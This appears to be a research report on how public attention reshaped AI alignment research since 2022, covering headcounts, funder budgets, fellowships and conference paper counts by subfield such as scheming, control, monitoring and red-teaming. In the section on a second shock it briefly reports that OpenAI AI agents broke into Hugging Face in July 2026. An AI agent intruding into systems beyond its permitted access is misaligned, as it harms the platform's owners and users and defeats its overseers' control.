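New grants peaked about seven years before a collapse and then declined. After the collapse, they fell more slowly than the earlier trend predicted, and papers in more than 80% of the collapsed subfields still acknowledged new grants. Kang and colleagues conclude that funding lags behind scientific opinion. But the earlier trend is a poor baseline, because extending it would bring new grants to zero three years after the collapse. The count also relies on acknowledgments in papers, so some of the grants counted as new may date from before the collapse.

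Researchers who published in a subfield shortly before it collapsed were less productive five and ten years later than those who had entered earlier. A collapse may damage the careers of late arrivals, as the end of the physics boom did. But late arrivals probably include more students and occasional contributors, who would have published less in any case.

The study's findings apply more to ideas that fail than to attention that passes. Interest in COVID-19 spread well beyond a small circle, with authors from every scientific field writing about it, but it still fell as the disease became less deadly.

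### Shocks to whole research systems

Even a famous boom can be too small to change the overall balance of science. Two of the worldwide jumps that Vorobeva and colleagues found, in 2002 and 2020, coincide with two of the five shocks, but the disciplines they name for 2002 don't include microbiology, so that jump was not the biodefense boom. Neither the nanotechnology program nor the Ice Bucket Challenge produced a worldwide jump. The data start in 1970, too late to cover Sputnik.

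One of the study's two measures gives more weight to shifts between distant disciplines, so a shift of 1% of papers from virology to aerospace engineering counts for more than the same shift from virology to immunology. The other measure counts both shifts equally. After 2003, the unweighted measure quickly returned to normal, while the weighted measure declined much more slowly. This suggests that shifts between distant disciplines continued for years.

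Vorobeva and colleagues also compared each country's mix of disciplines in every pair of years, which tests persistence better than measuring yearly change does. The American mix was stable except for a major change around 2001. The study has no funding data that might show whether the September 11 attacks caused that change.

A surge of papers can also leave the connections within a field almost unchanged. *Integration vs segregation* (2024) examined links between disciplines in infectious-disease research from 1995 to 2022. The number of coronavirus papers rose sharply, with relatively little effect on those links. To check for a delayed effect, the researchers looked at Zika, which had a longer record after its outbreak, and found no good evidence of one.

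Gao and Ding (2026), in *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure*, examined 17,952 Estonian project records from 2000 to 2019 to see how research funding changed after war began in the Donbas region of Ukraine in 2014. They compared the wording of each project with abstracts about war and crises, and with other abstracts from the same fields and years. Language about technologies with both civilian and military uses increased, but explicit language about war did not. The shift was immediate when they weighted projects by funding, and more gradual among projects in general.

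To measure concentration, Gao and Ding scored projects on eight areas, such as energy, medicine and computer science, and calculated the entropy of the areas' shares:

*H* = −Σ *q* ln *q*

Here *q* is the share of one area. If all eight areas have equal shares, *H* is about 2.08. If one area takes half and the other seven divide the rest equally, *H* falls to about 1.67. In Estonia, entropy reached its lowest point in 2016 and rose again in 2017. Gao and Ding call the narrowing temporary, but in 2018 and 2019, the last two years of data, research was still more concentrated than in most years before 2014.

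The study presents the change as a real shift in research rather than relabeling. Its evidence can't establish this, because all its scores come from the wording of project descriptions. An applicant could present an unchanged energy project as a contribution to national resilience without mentioning war. The study also has no comparison country, and its main estimates use only 20 yearly values.

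### The shocks nobody remembers

All five booms are famous, which makes them a biased sample. Suppose 100 shocks hit research fields and only ten have effects that last a decade. If historians write only about those ten, any five cases taken from their books will show lasting effects, even though the other 90 shocks had none.

Large samples can have the same problem. Coles and colleagues chose their 25 crises partly because the number of papers using the relevant keywords had grown sharply, and followed each for only three years. Their data are useful for studying how researchers respond to a crisis, but not for estimating how often a crisis changes a field, or for how long.

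The World Health Organization's outbreak alerts are a better sample, because Zhou and colleagues did not choose them for their fame or their effect on research. The typical alert led to more research, though the effect was weaker for familiar diseases, so shocks don't have to be famous to affect a field. Jin and colleagues' study of prizes also included many topics that did not outgrow the topics they were matched with. Both samples suggest that the five booms are a poor guide to how large or lasting the effect of an ordinary shock will be.

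### Predictions for another field

The cases still suggest two predictions that researchers could check in another field. Newcomers should account for most of the change in the field's mix of problems, and incumbents should change their vocabulary more than their methods. Testing this requires following individual researchers. If incumbents caused most of the change without an emergency as severe as a pandemic, the first prediction is wrong.

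If a boom brings its own money, work on less popular problems should hold steady or grow in absolute terms. Any losses should occur mainly where the popular problem competes for fixed resources, such as supervisors' time or an existing budget. A broad decline in other work while money and staff were plentiful would be evidence against this prediction.

Some years after attention peaks, the field should be smaller than at its height but larger than before the shock. It should shrink faster if most newcomers kept another specialty than if most trained in the field itself.

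If some of the newly popular ideas turn out to be wrong, subfields whose citations come mainly from close collaborators should be the most likely to collapse. New grants should peak several years before citations fall. Researchers could test both predictions by recording who cites each subfield before they know which ones will collapse.

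## Alignment since 2022: money and people

The number of people doing technical research on AI safety roughly doubled in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, close to its previous growth rate. The number working on policy and governance seems to have grown much faster. Funding grew too, but its steepest rise came in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT. Most figures on people and money cover AI safety, the wider field around alignment, which also includes interpretability (research on what happens inside a trained model), tests for dangerous capabilities, and governance.

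### How AI risk became a public subject

ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, but the dangers of AI became a major public topic only over the following year. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In November, Britain held the first AI safety summit, and the British and American governments announced institutes to test advanced AI. It makes sense to date the shock to the year between ChatGPT's release and the summit.

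ChatGPT and GPT-4 brought publicity, but they were also evidence that AI was improving quickly, so the need for safety research may have grown along with the attention, as happened with COVID-19. The field also lost a source of money shortly before ChatGPT's release. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founders had started a large grant program that covered AI safety, went bankrupt on November 11, 2022. Comparing the field's funding just before and just after ChatGPT would therefore mix the effects of the two events.

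Governments later used the word "safety" less. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and India called the summit it hosted a year later the AI Impact Summit. But AI has stayed in the news, so alignment, unlike ALS research, has not yet had a quiet period that would show whether its growth persists without public attention.

### The field before ChatGPT

The most detailed public counts come from an analyst who estimated the size of the field in 2022 and again in September 2025. The 2022 estimate was about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 100 in other work, with two half-time workers counting as one FTE. Several other estimates from 2022 put the technical field at only 100 to 200 people, so the starting point is uncertain.

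The oldest organization was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), founded in 2000. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, Berkeley had the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and DeepMind and OpenAI had small safety teams. Anthropic, now one of the largest AI companies, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit laboratory, had both started in 2021.

Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, was the largest funder. Longterm Wiki, a machine-generated reference site, repeats an outside estimate that the foundation spent about $336 million on AI safety from 2017 to 2024, an average of $42 million a year.

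### Counting people

For the 2022 count, the analyst listed organizations and estimated each one's research staff from websites, publications, LinkedIn and conversations with people who worked there. The analyst then looked up recent authors on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and added about 80 people from outside these organizations, such as independent researchers. For the 2025 count, the analyst found organizations with an AI search tool, visited their websites and made an informed guess about the size of each one's staff. This gave about 600 technical and 500 non-technical full-time equivalents.

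Doubling in three years means growing by 26% a year (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The analyst fitted a growth rate of 28% a year to the technical field's history up to 2022, and 21% to its history up to 2025. On these figures, the shock barely changed the growth rate of technical research.

However, the counts are too rough to rule out a moderate acceleration. The 2025 history assumes that every organization has had its present staff since its founding, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. This makes the early field look too large and its growth too slow. The two counts also cover different people. Without the 80 individuals added in 2022, technical growth is about 40% a year. This probably overcorrects, because the 2025 list includes some academic groups and training programs that the first list covered only through those individuals.

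Both counts miss researchers who work on safety without calling it that, and the 2025 list leaves out many Chinese groups. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI put its technical staff at about 18 full-time equivalents, while the list gave 10. The list also overcounts in places, since one organization appears twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. An undercount doesn't affect the growth rate if the same share of researchers is missed each year, but academic work may well have grown faster than the listed organizations. The number of safety papers at major machine learning conferences rose more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026.

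Non-technical work grew fivefold, or 71% a year. The European AI Office and the British and American institutes, none of which existed in 2022, accounted for about 85 of the 500 FTEs. Campaign groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI also started after ChatGPT. Public attention should affect non-technical work most directly, because governments and campaigners respond to voters.

Some of the fivefold increase comes from broader counting, though. The analyst counted about 4 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge institute founded in 2016, in the first count and 25 in the second. Someone who works there thought only about a quarter of the 25 were relevant. The number of researchers with the tag "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles also rose, from 45 to more than 300, but researchers can add the tag without doing any new research.

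Much of the technical growth happened in new organizations. Those that started in 2023 or later had about 240 of the 620 technical FTEs on the 2025 list, including 50 at the British institute. The list assigns each organization to one subject. Interpretability had about 120 FTEs, a third of them at Anthropic. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goals, reasoning and agency are in an idealized AI system, had only 8. It had lost MIRI's 10 researchers in 2024, a loss in absolute numbers, but MIRI as an organization turned to public advocacy, not to a more popular kind of alignment research.

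Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the safety staff at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people.

### Old funders with larger budgets

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

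The table shows the five funders expected to give the most to AI safety in 2026, in millions of dollars. The figures come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), and many are its author's estimates.

| Funder | Founded | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2011 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2025, in its present form | 0 | 250 |
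| Macroscopic | 2019 | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2019 | 35 | 30 |

The bulletin covers eleven funders, which together gave about $550 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70% of this, and the four funders in the table that existed before ChatGPT supplied about 95%. The amounts overlap slightly because some funders give through others. Still, the early growth came mostly from donors who already cared about the subject rather than from those won over by the publicity. The OpenAI Foundation is the first large exception. It plans to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

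Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Another $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organization. Because some of this money is spread over several years, the field's actual spending should rise more gradually than the totals suggest. Coefficient Giving is also increasing its grants for global health and farm animal welfare, so it doesn't seem to be diverting money from its other causes to AI safety.

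### What the funders asked for

When one foundation supplies most of a field's money, its calls for proposals can influence what the whole field studies. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) invited proposals in 21 research areas, and the foundation expected to spend about $40 million within five months. It offered to pay for computing and for setting up new university laboratories, two of the costs that make it hard to change topic.

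The foundation marked eight areas as favorites, including experiments on whether models pretend to be aligned during training, attempts to make models misbehave despite their safeguards, and practical uses of interpretability. It set a higher bar for three other areas and encouraged applicants who had a choice to avoid them. These were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, entirely new approaches to aligning AI far more capable than people, and model designs that would be easier to understand.

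Open Philanthropy saw value in these three areas. It wrote that making superhuman AI safe seems to require fundamental research, and it acknowledged that its list favored subjects its evaluators knew. A high bar may be sensible where good work is hard to recognize. But a researcher with one experimental idea and one conceptual idea had a clear financial reason to propose the experiment. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* describes the foundation's separate call for governance work, which covered six areas, including law, international governance and the policies of AI companies.

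The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sought researchers from a wider range of fields. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project to study how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divided these problems into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical. The UK government's official listing, *The Alignment Project*, welcomed researchers "who may have never considered this topic before".

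UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, fewer than 8% of the total. The £27 million in funding came from governments, foundations and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. One group of grantees, led by economists at Yale and MIT, is applying the theory of rules and incentives to AI systems. Another, at Stanford, is trying to make model training more predictable.

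An economist who can answer a question in economic terms doesn't have to change research direction as much, so based on Myers's findings, this kind of funding call should attract more outsiders for the same money. It also makes relabeling easier, since researchers may only need to write a new introduction to familiar theory.

By 2026, Coefficient Giving wanted people to start organizations. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, it closed an open call for proposals to give its staff time for strategy and recruiting founders. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* lists some gaps it wanted founders to fill, such as policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how models should behave. Coefficient Giving then opened a public call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, with a bounty for successful referrals.

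Grantmakers who search for founders can fill gaps that no applicant has noticed, but they also gain more say over which organizations exist. Only a few dozen people in the world make AI safety grants. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from just one person besides its main investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, the foundation approved $10 million for him to set up an institute. Moving this fast is a great help to good projects, but it leaves little time for anyone to object.

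### Fellowships and who chooses the topic

Many people enter technical AI safety through a fellowship, where they spend a few months on a project with an experienced researcher. One of the best known is MATS, which began as a program for alignment researchers and now also covers other parts of AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, it took 60 of 461 applicants in the summer of 2023 and had 15 mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors three years later, in its largest program to date.

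MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists seven tracks for applicants to choose from: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, system security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, fellows then develop a research direction with their mentors and become more independent over time. Many mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, so a newcomer's first topic depends heavily on what established researchers at these organizations want to study. If newcomers change the field's mix of problems, the researchers who supervise them may still be making much of that decision.

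Funders also take part in the training. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement with Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Fellows there may investigate grants, encourage researchers to take up neglected work, or draft a section of a future call for proposals under Mendel's guidance. Newcomers to the field can thus help decide which research gets funded.

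MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This suggests that entrants stay, but the program selects people who already want such careers, and some would have entered the field without it. People can also join a company's safety team directly, where the company largely decides what they work on. Professors who move their university groups toward safety have more freedom to choose their topics, if they can get funding for them.

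The number of newcomers may be growing faster than the number of people who can supervise them. Technical fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, three to four times the number of technical FTEs on the 2025 list. Some people take more than one fellowship, and the list is incomplete, but the listed organizations could hardly hire most of the graduates. Despite the large number of places, many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Hiring managers at these organizations look for people who can work with little supervision, because experienced researchers have little time to provide it. American physics departments were similarly short of teachers' time in the 1950s.

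### A second shock in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyze the attack. A month later, Coefficient Giving committed as much money to AI safety as it had in all of 2025, which could look like a response to the incident.

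But much of the growth was already under way. Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million in November 2025, and its staff worked to speed up grants in the spring of 2026. The total reported on Longview Philanthropy's website tripled between the end of 2025 and June 2026. Coefficient Giving attributes its expansion to signs that extremely powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and to a wave of new donations that it expects. It wants organizations to hire and plan now so that they can spend those donations well.

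Much of the expected wealth comes from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price at the time of the company's October filing. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values the pledge at $112 billion at the public offering price. But the filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, and the founders have not decided who will receive the money or when.

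Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion in late November, into a charitable fund, and it matches the stock that employees pledge to charity. Canelakes estimates that the fund, the pledges and the match total about $144 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $1.4 billion, more than the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Most of the money isn't available yet. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until that November. A fall in Anthropic's share price would also leave less money for research on the risks of the company's own products.

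When the British government announced its first alignment grants in February 2026, it promised a second round, according to its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, UK AISI wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar program was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

Applications would be a better test of whether the events of 2026 drew in new people. Britain's program received its 800 applications in its first round, so there is no earlier figure to compare them with, and the MATS figure is from 2023. If there was a second attention shock, applications from people with no earlier interest in AI safety should jump after July 2026. So far, the evidence shows a sudden increase in funding, which the largest funder attributes to AI's progress and the prospect of new donors.

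## Alignment since 2022: which problems the papers address

AI safety papers made up about 1% of papers at the three leading machine learning conferences in 2022 and more than 8% in 2026. Most of them study, train or attack existing models. Theoretical work on idealized agents has fallen to less than 1% of safety papers, though the number of such papers has hardly changed.

### Safety papers at three conferences

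Machine learning researchers publish much of their best-known work at conferences, which review papers as journals do in other fields. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 on. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety of advanced AI, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subfields and scored how central safety was to the paper.

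| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The growth of the conferences explains little of the rise in safety papers. If safety papers had kept their 2022 share of accepted papers, the 2026 conferences would have accepted about 115 of them instead of 999.

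The number of safety papers more than tripled between 2023 and 2024. Submission deadlines for the 2023 conferences fell between September 2022 and May 2023, so much of that work began before ChatGPT's release or within a few months of it. The 2024 conferences were the first whose deadlines all fell well after the release. The 2026 figures can't reflect the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the papers were submitted months earlier.

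Research on language models was also growing fast. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted papers with a language-model keyword at five AI conferences. There were fewer than 340 a year up to 2022, 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The count rose fourfold in those last two years, while safety papers rose sevenfold. The two counts cover different conferences, but safety research seems to have grown faster than research on language models, which many safety papers study. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grouped papers from 22 conferences by similarity rather than by fixed classes, and also found the steepest growth in safety and robustness.

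A model that reads only titles and abstracts can't distinguish new work from relabeled work, so part of the rise may be a change in wording. The three conferences also aren't typical of AI research. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a Georgetown University project that tracks new technologies, puts safety at only 2% of all AI research, using its own definition of safety.

### What the safety papers study

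The table divides the 2,328 safety papers by subfield. About nine in ten appeared in 2024 or later, so the totals mostly describe the field after the boom began.

| Subfield | What it studies | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a trained model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to follow human preferences or rules | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Keeping models reliable when someone manipulates their inputs | 298 |
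| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether models could, for example, help with a serious attack | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of bad behavior | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks when AI systems interact | 45 |
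| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are doing | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Goals, reasoning and agency in idealized systems | 27 |
| Policy and governance | Rules for developing and using AI | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried | 9 |
| Four others | Strategy, biological risk, AI welfare, and models made to misbehave for study | 18 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Scheming and deception, monitoring, and dangerous-capability evaluations grew from almost no papers.

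### Authors from outside the safety organizations

The researchers behind the dataset also searched the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. At least one was named in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, and in 150 of the 954 whose text they could retrieve in 2026. The number of papers naming one rose thirtyfold, but their share fell from 56% to 16% because the number of other safety papers rose from 4 to 804. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%.

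Most of the growth in conference papers therefore came from outside the organizations that specialize in safety, and headcounts of the field mainly cover those organizations. The authors weren't necessarily new to the subject, since a university group without money from a safety funder could have studied robustness for years.

Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, about 5% of the total. No other philanthropic funder appears in more than 10. The foundation can't have directly determined what most conference authors studied, but it may have influenced some of them through fellowships or the research they read.

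Company researchers often contributed to papers that someone else led. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 safety papers but led only 42, fewer than the 48 credited to the MATS fellowship.

### Agent foundations in shares and in papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) provides figures on how the mix of subfields changed, though its main subject is how rarely safety research deals with harm to Black people. Silva and Oduro classified 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences: ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS, one other general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. They used a language model to pick out possible safety and ethics papers, then to recheck those with longer instructions and drop any in which safety or ethics was only a side issue. This left 34 safety papers for 2020 and 1,282 for 2025.

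Agent foundations made up 17.6% of the 34 papers in 2020, or about 6 papers, and 0.6% of the 1,282 papers in 2025, or about 8.

| Group of subfields | Share, 2020 | Papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 | Papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 6 | 0.6% | 8 |
| Interpretability and understanding | 55.9% | 19 | 32.5% | 417 |
| Attacking or constraining models | 18% | 6 | 60% | about 770 |
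| All safety papers | 100% | 34 | 100% | 1,282 |

Silva and Oduro's statement that agent foundations "almost disappeared" is true of its share of papers but not of their number. They found 37 papers on it over the six years, including 23 in the middle four, or almost 6 a year. Its share at these conferences fell because papers on other topics increased, not because they replaced work on it. The same is true of interpretability, whose share fell by 23 percentage points while its number of papers grew more than 20-fold.

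Some displacement could have occurred despite the steady count, if the researchers who published in 2020 left for more popular subjects and newcomers replaced them. Nobody seems to have tracked individual researchers to check. The subfield also did not keep pace with the conferences, which accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. At its 2020 share of accepted papers, agent foundations would have had about 17 papers in 2025, nine more than it did. That shortfall is a loss only if the subfield would have grown that fast without the boom, and its six papers in 2020 are too few to support a forecast.

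A third of the papers in the "attacking or constraining models" group over the six years are on alignment training, so the shift toward that group is easy to misread. Teaching a model to act on its users' intentions is central to alignment, and many researchers would not call it a constraint. The other two thirds are mainly on red-teaming, adversarial robustness, safeguards and tests for harmful behavior.

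At the ten conferences, the boom in safety research did not reduce the amount of research on AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. By 2025, when safety papers overtook them, ethics papers had risen from 318 a year to 1,213, and from about 5% of all accepted papers to 6%. At the machine learning and language conferences alone, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2%.

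### Why the early years look different in the two datasets

In the count of three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, but Silva and Oduro find that more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were on interpretability and understanding. Much of this disagreement comes from how Silva and Oduro defined safety. They counted adversarial robustness as safety only for language models and AI agents, and put work on narrow vision models under reliability. Most adversarial robustness research in 2020 used image classifiers, so they excluded it. They did include interpretability research on very small models if it gave a general insight into how models work. Over all years, they found 127 papers on adversarial robustness at ten conferences, while the three-conference count has 298, though it also covers 2019 and 2026.

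The choice of conferences may have added to the difference. Only Silva and Oduro included language processing conferences, and researchers in that field were already examining what language models had learned.

The early numbers are also small. In a year with 34 papers, moving one to another subfield changes a share by three percentage points. When a second language model repeated part of the classification, it assigned 85% of the papers to the same group of subfields, so several of the 34 could easily belong elsewhere. Silva and Oduro mark the shares for years with fewer than 50 papers as unstable. Their first year may also have been unusual, since *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier collection of research on the safety of very powerful AI, shows a surprising drop in technical work between 2019 and 2020.

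The two datasets give more similar results over the whole period, in which most papers are from recent years. Interpretability, alignment training and red-teaming together account for 60% of safety papers in the three-conference dataset and 72% in the ten-conference dataset. Agent foundations accounts for between 1% and 2% in both.

A broader definition would change the picture much more. Roytburg and Miller counted general work on robustness and uncertainty as safety. Of 1,882 papers they called safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as safety in their first screening. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review that also defines safety broadly, found many papers on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error without taking dangerous actions. A field defined this broadly was already sizable before ChatGPT, so its growth and change of direction look less dramatic.

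### Company and university research

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared the research of five AI companies and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. From 9,439 papers on generative AI, they picked out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They split credit for each paper among its authors, so a company that employed two of a paper's four authors was credited with half a paper.

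Company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Research on ethics and bias came mostly from universities. Companies devoted 16% of their generative AI research to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for this work than any of the six universities, so their choice of problems probably affected what others studied.

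Strauss and colleagues argue that companies neglect the risks of AI systems already in use. They searched titles and abstracts for terms related to these risks, including misinformation, persuasion, medicine, finance and copyright. After dividing credit by author, they found 67 company papers, or 4% of the companies' generative AI research, and 217 university papers, or 6%. These shares are close, so if this is neglect, universities are neglecting the risks too. The percentages also cover more than safety research. A paper on using AI in a hospital counts even if it doesn't address safety, and only 26% of the medical papers were classed as safety or reliability research.

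Conference papers also mostly use laboratory tests. Silva and Oduro found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements and fewer than 1% on evidence from deployed systems. Companies hold most of the records of how people use their models, so outside researchers cannot easily study deployed systems.

Published papers are an increasingly uncertain guide to what companies study. Strauss and colleagues found signs that public AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be withholding results from competitors. Their study also excludes system cards, the reports companies publish on testing a new model. A company that moved its safety researchers from writing papers to testing its next product would therefore appear to be doing less safety research.

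### Work that appears elsewhere

Conference data also miss reports, blog posts, workshop papers and rejected submissions. Control is the clearest example. Although the well-funded Redwood Research specializes in it, the three conferences accepted only nine papers on it in eight years, and *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* found none from companies. One reader of that survey objected that counting papers ignores their quality and leaves out useful research that never becomes a paper.

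*A Genealogy of AI Safety* searched the wider pool of preprints on arXiv for phrases connected with AI safety. It found 351 papers from 2021, 427 from 2022, 890 from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025. As at the conferences, the number roughly doubled in 2023 and rose even faster in 2024. But a phrase search is more sensitive to relabeling than a classifier applied to the whole abstract.

The same search shows how a subfield can drop out of the safety literature once its methods are widely used. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training, began partly as alignment research. It helped make ChatGPT possible and became a standard way to train commercial models. Preprints on it and related methods rose from 43 in 2022 to 1,777 in 2025. Many of their authors probably just want a better product, and a classifier may reasonably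 not count such papers as safety research. The number of papers counted as alignment training therefore depends heavily on how the classifier treats this work.

The search is nearly useless for agent foundations because the term hardly appears in preprints before 2024, although the research is much older. A count of the phrase could therefore make a shrinking subfield look like a growing one. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* also lists events in the field's history, such as the founding of organizations and the publication of important papers. Work on foundations and strategy accounts for 67% of the events from 2005 to 2013 and 6% of those from 2024 to mid-2026. However, the earlier figure is based on only nine events, and the list covers recent years in much more detail.

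Trends can differ between outlets even when the same researchers measure them in the same way. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers 14,648 papers on the limitations of language models from 2022 to early 2025. Among preprints, the mix of topics shifted toward security and alignment. It stayed fairly stable in a set of conference and journal papers, mostly on language processing.

Much alignment theory appears on web forums. On LessWrong, one of the main ones, no major subject accounted for more than 30% of posts in 2021. Posts about AI then surged in April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and came to dominate the site. The number of posts about rationality and other subjects held steady, so here too their share fell because AI posts increased. These figures treat AI as a single subject and don't separate theory from experiments.

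Some theorists still publish mainly on the forum. In *Open Thread Winter 2025/26*, an organizer of the Dovetail fellowship in agent foundations explains that its fellows usually write LessWrong posts about their work. None of these posts would appear in the conference data. The data also might not show a loss of theorists elsewhere. MIRI lost its ten agent foundations researchers in 2024, but the conferences accepted slightly more papers on the subject in 2025 than in an average earlier year. The researchers who counted papers at the three conferences suggest classifying preprints and forum posts next. Until someone does, the finding that agent foundations held steady applies only to the small part of the work that reaches a conference.

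## Whether public attention redirected alignment research

Most alignment papers now study language models, and most of them appeared after ChatGPT. Publicity may have caused this shift, but capable models also made old questions testable, and companies needed models that would follow instructions. The two years before ChatGPT help separate these explanations, because researchers already had a powerful language model and the public was paying little attention.

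### What changed before ChatGPT

OpenAI published GPT-3 in mid-2020. The model could often do a new task after seeing a few examples, and alignment researchers could easily observe in it some of the problems they had discussed in the abstract. For example, a model trained to continue text may repeat a popular falsehood even when it could have given the right answer. In 2021, researchers released TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test for this. Anthropic and Redwood Research, which both experiment on language models, started the same year.

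MIRI, the field's oldest organization, also changed course before ChatGPT. It had concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, but in 2017 it shifted most of its effort to a new program to find a basis for AI that people could align. The program avoided relying on gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that this program had "largely failed". He and MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, partly because progress was slow compared with how soon they thought very powerful AI might arrive. Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the reason, since Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year and MIRI skipped its winter fundraiser, partly because support had been so strong.

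The failed program was separate from agent foundations, which MIRI continued on a smaller scale. MIRI's 2024 strategy update reports that the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI had not tried to expand it. MIRI also helped set up shared offices for Redwood and similar groups. Although it was the main center for alignment theory, it often advised applicants who didn't fit its own unusual research to try Redwood, which experimented on real models.

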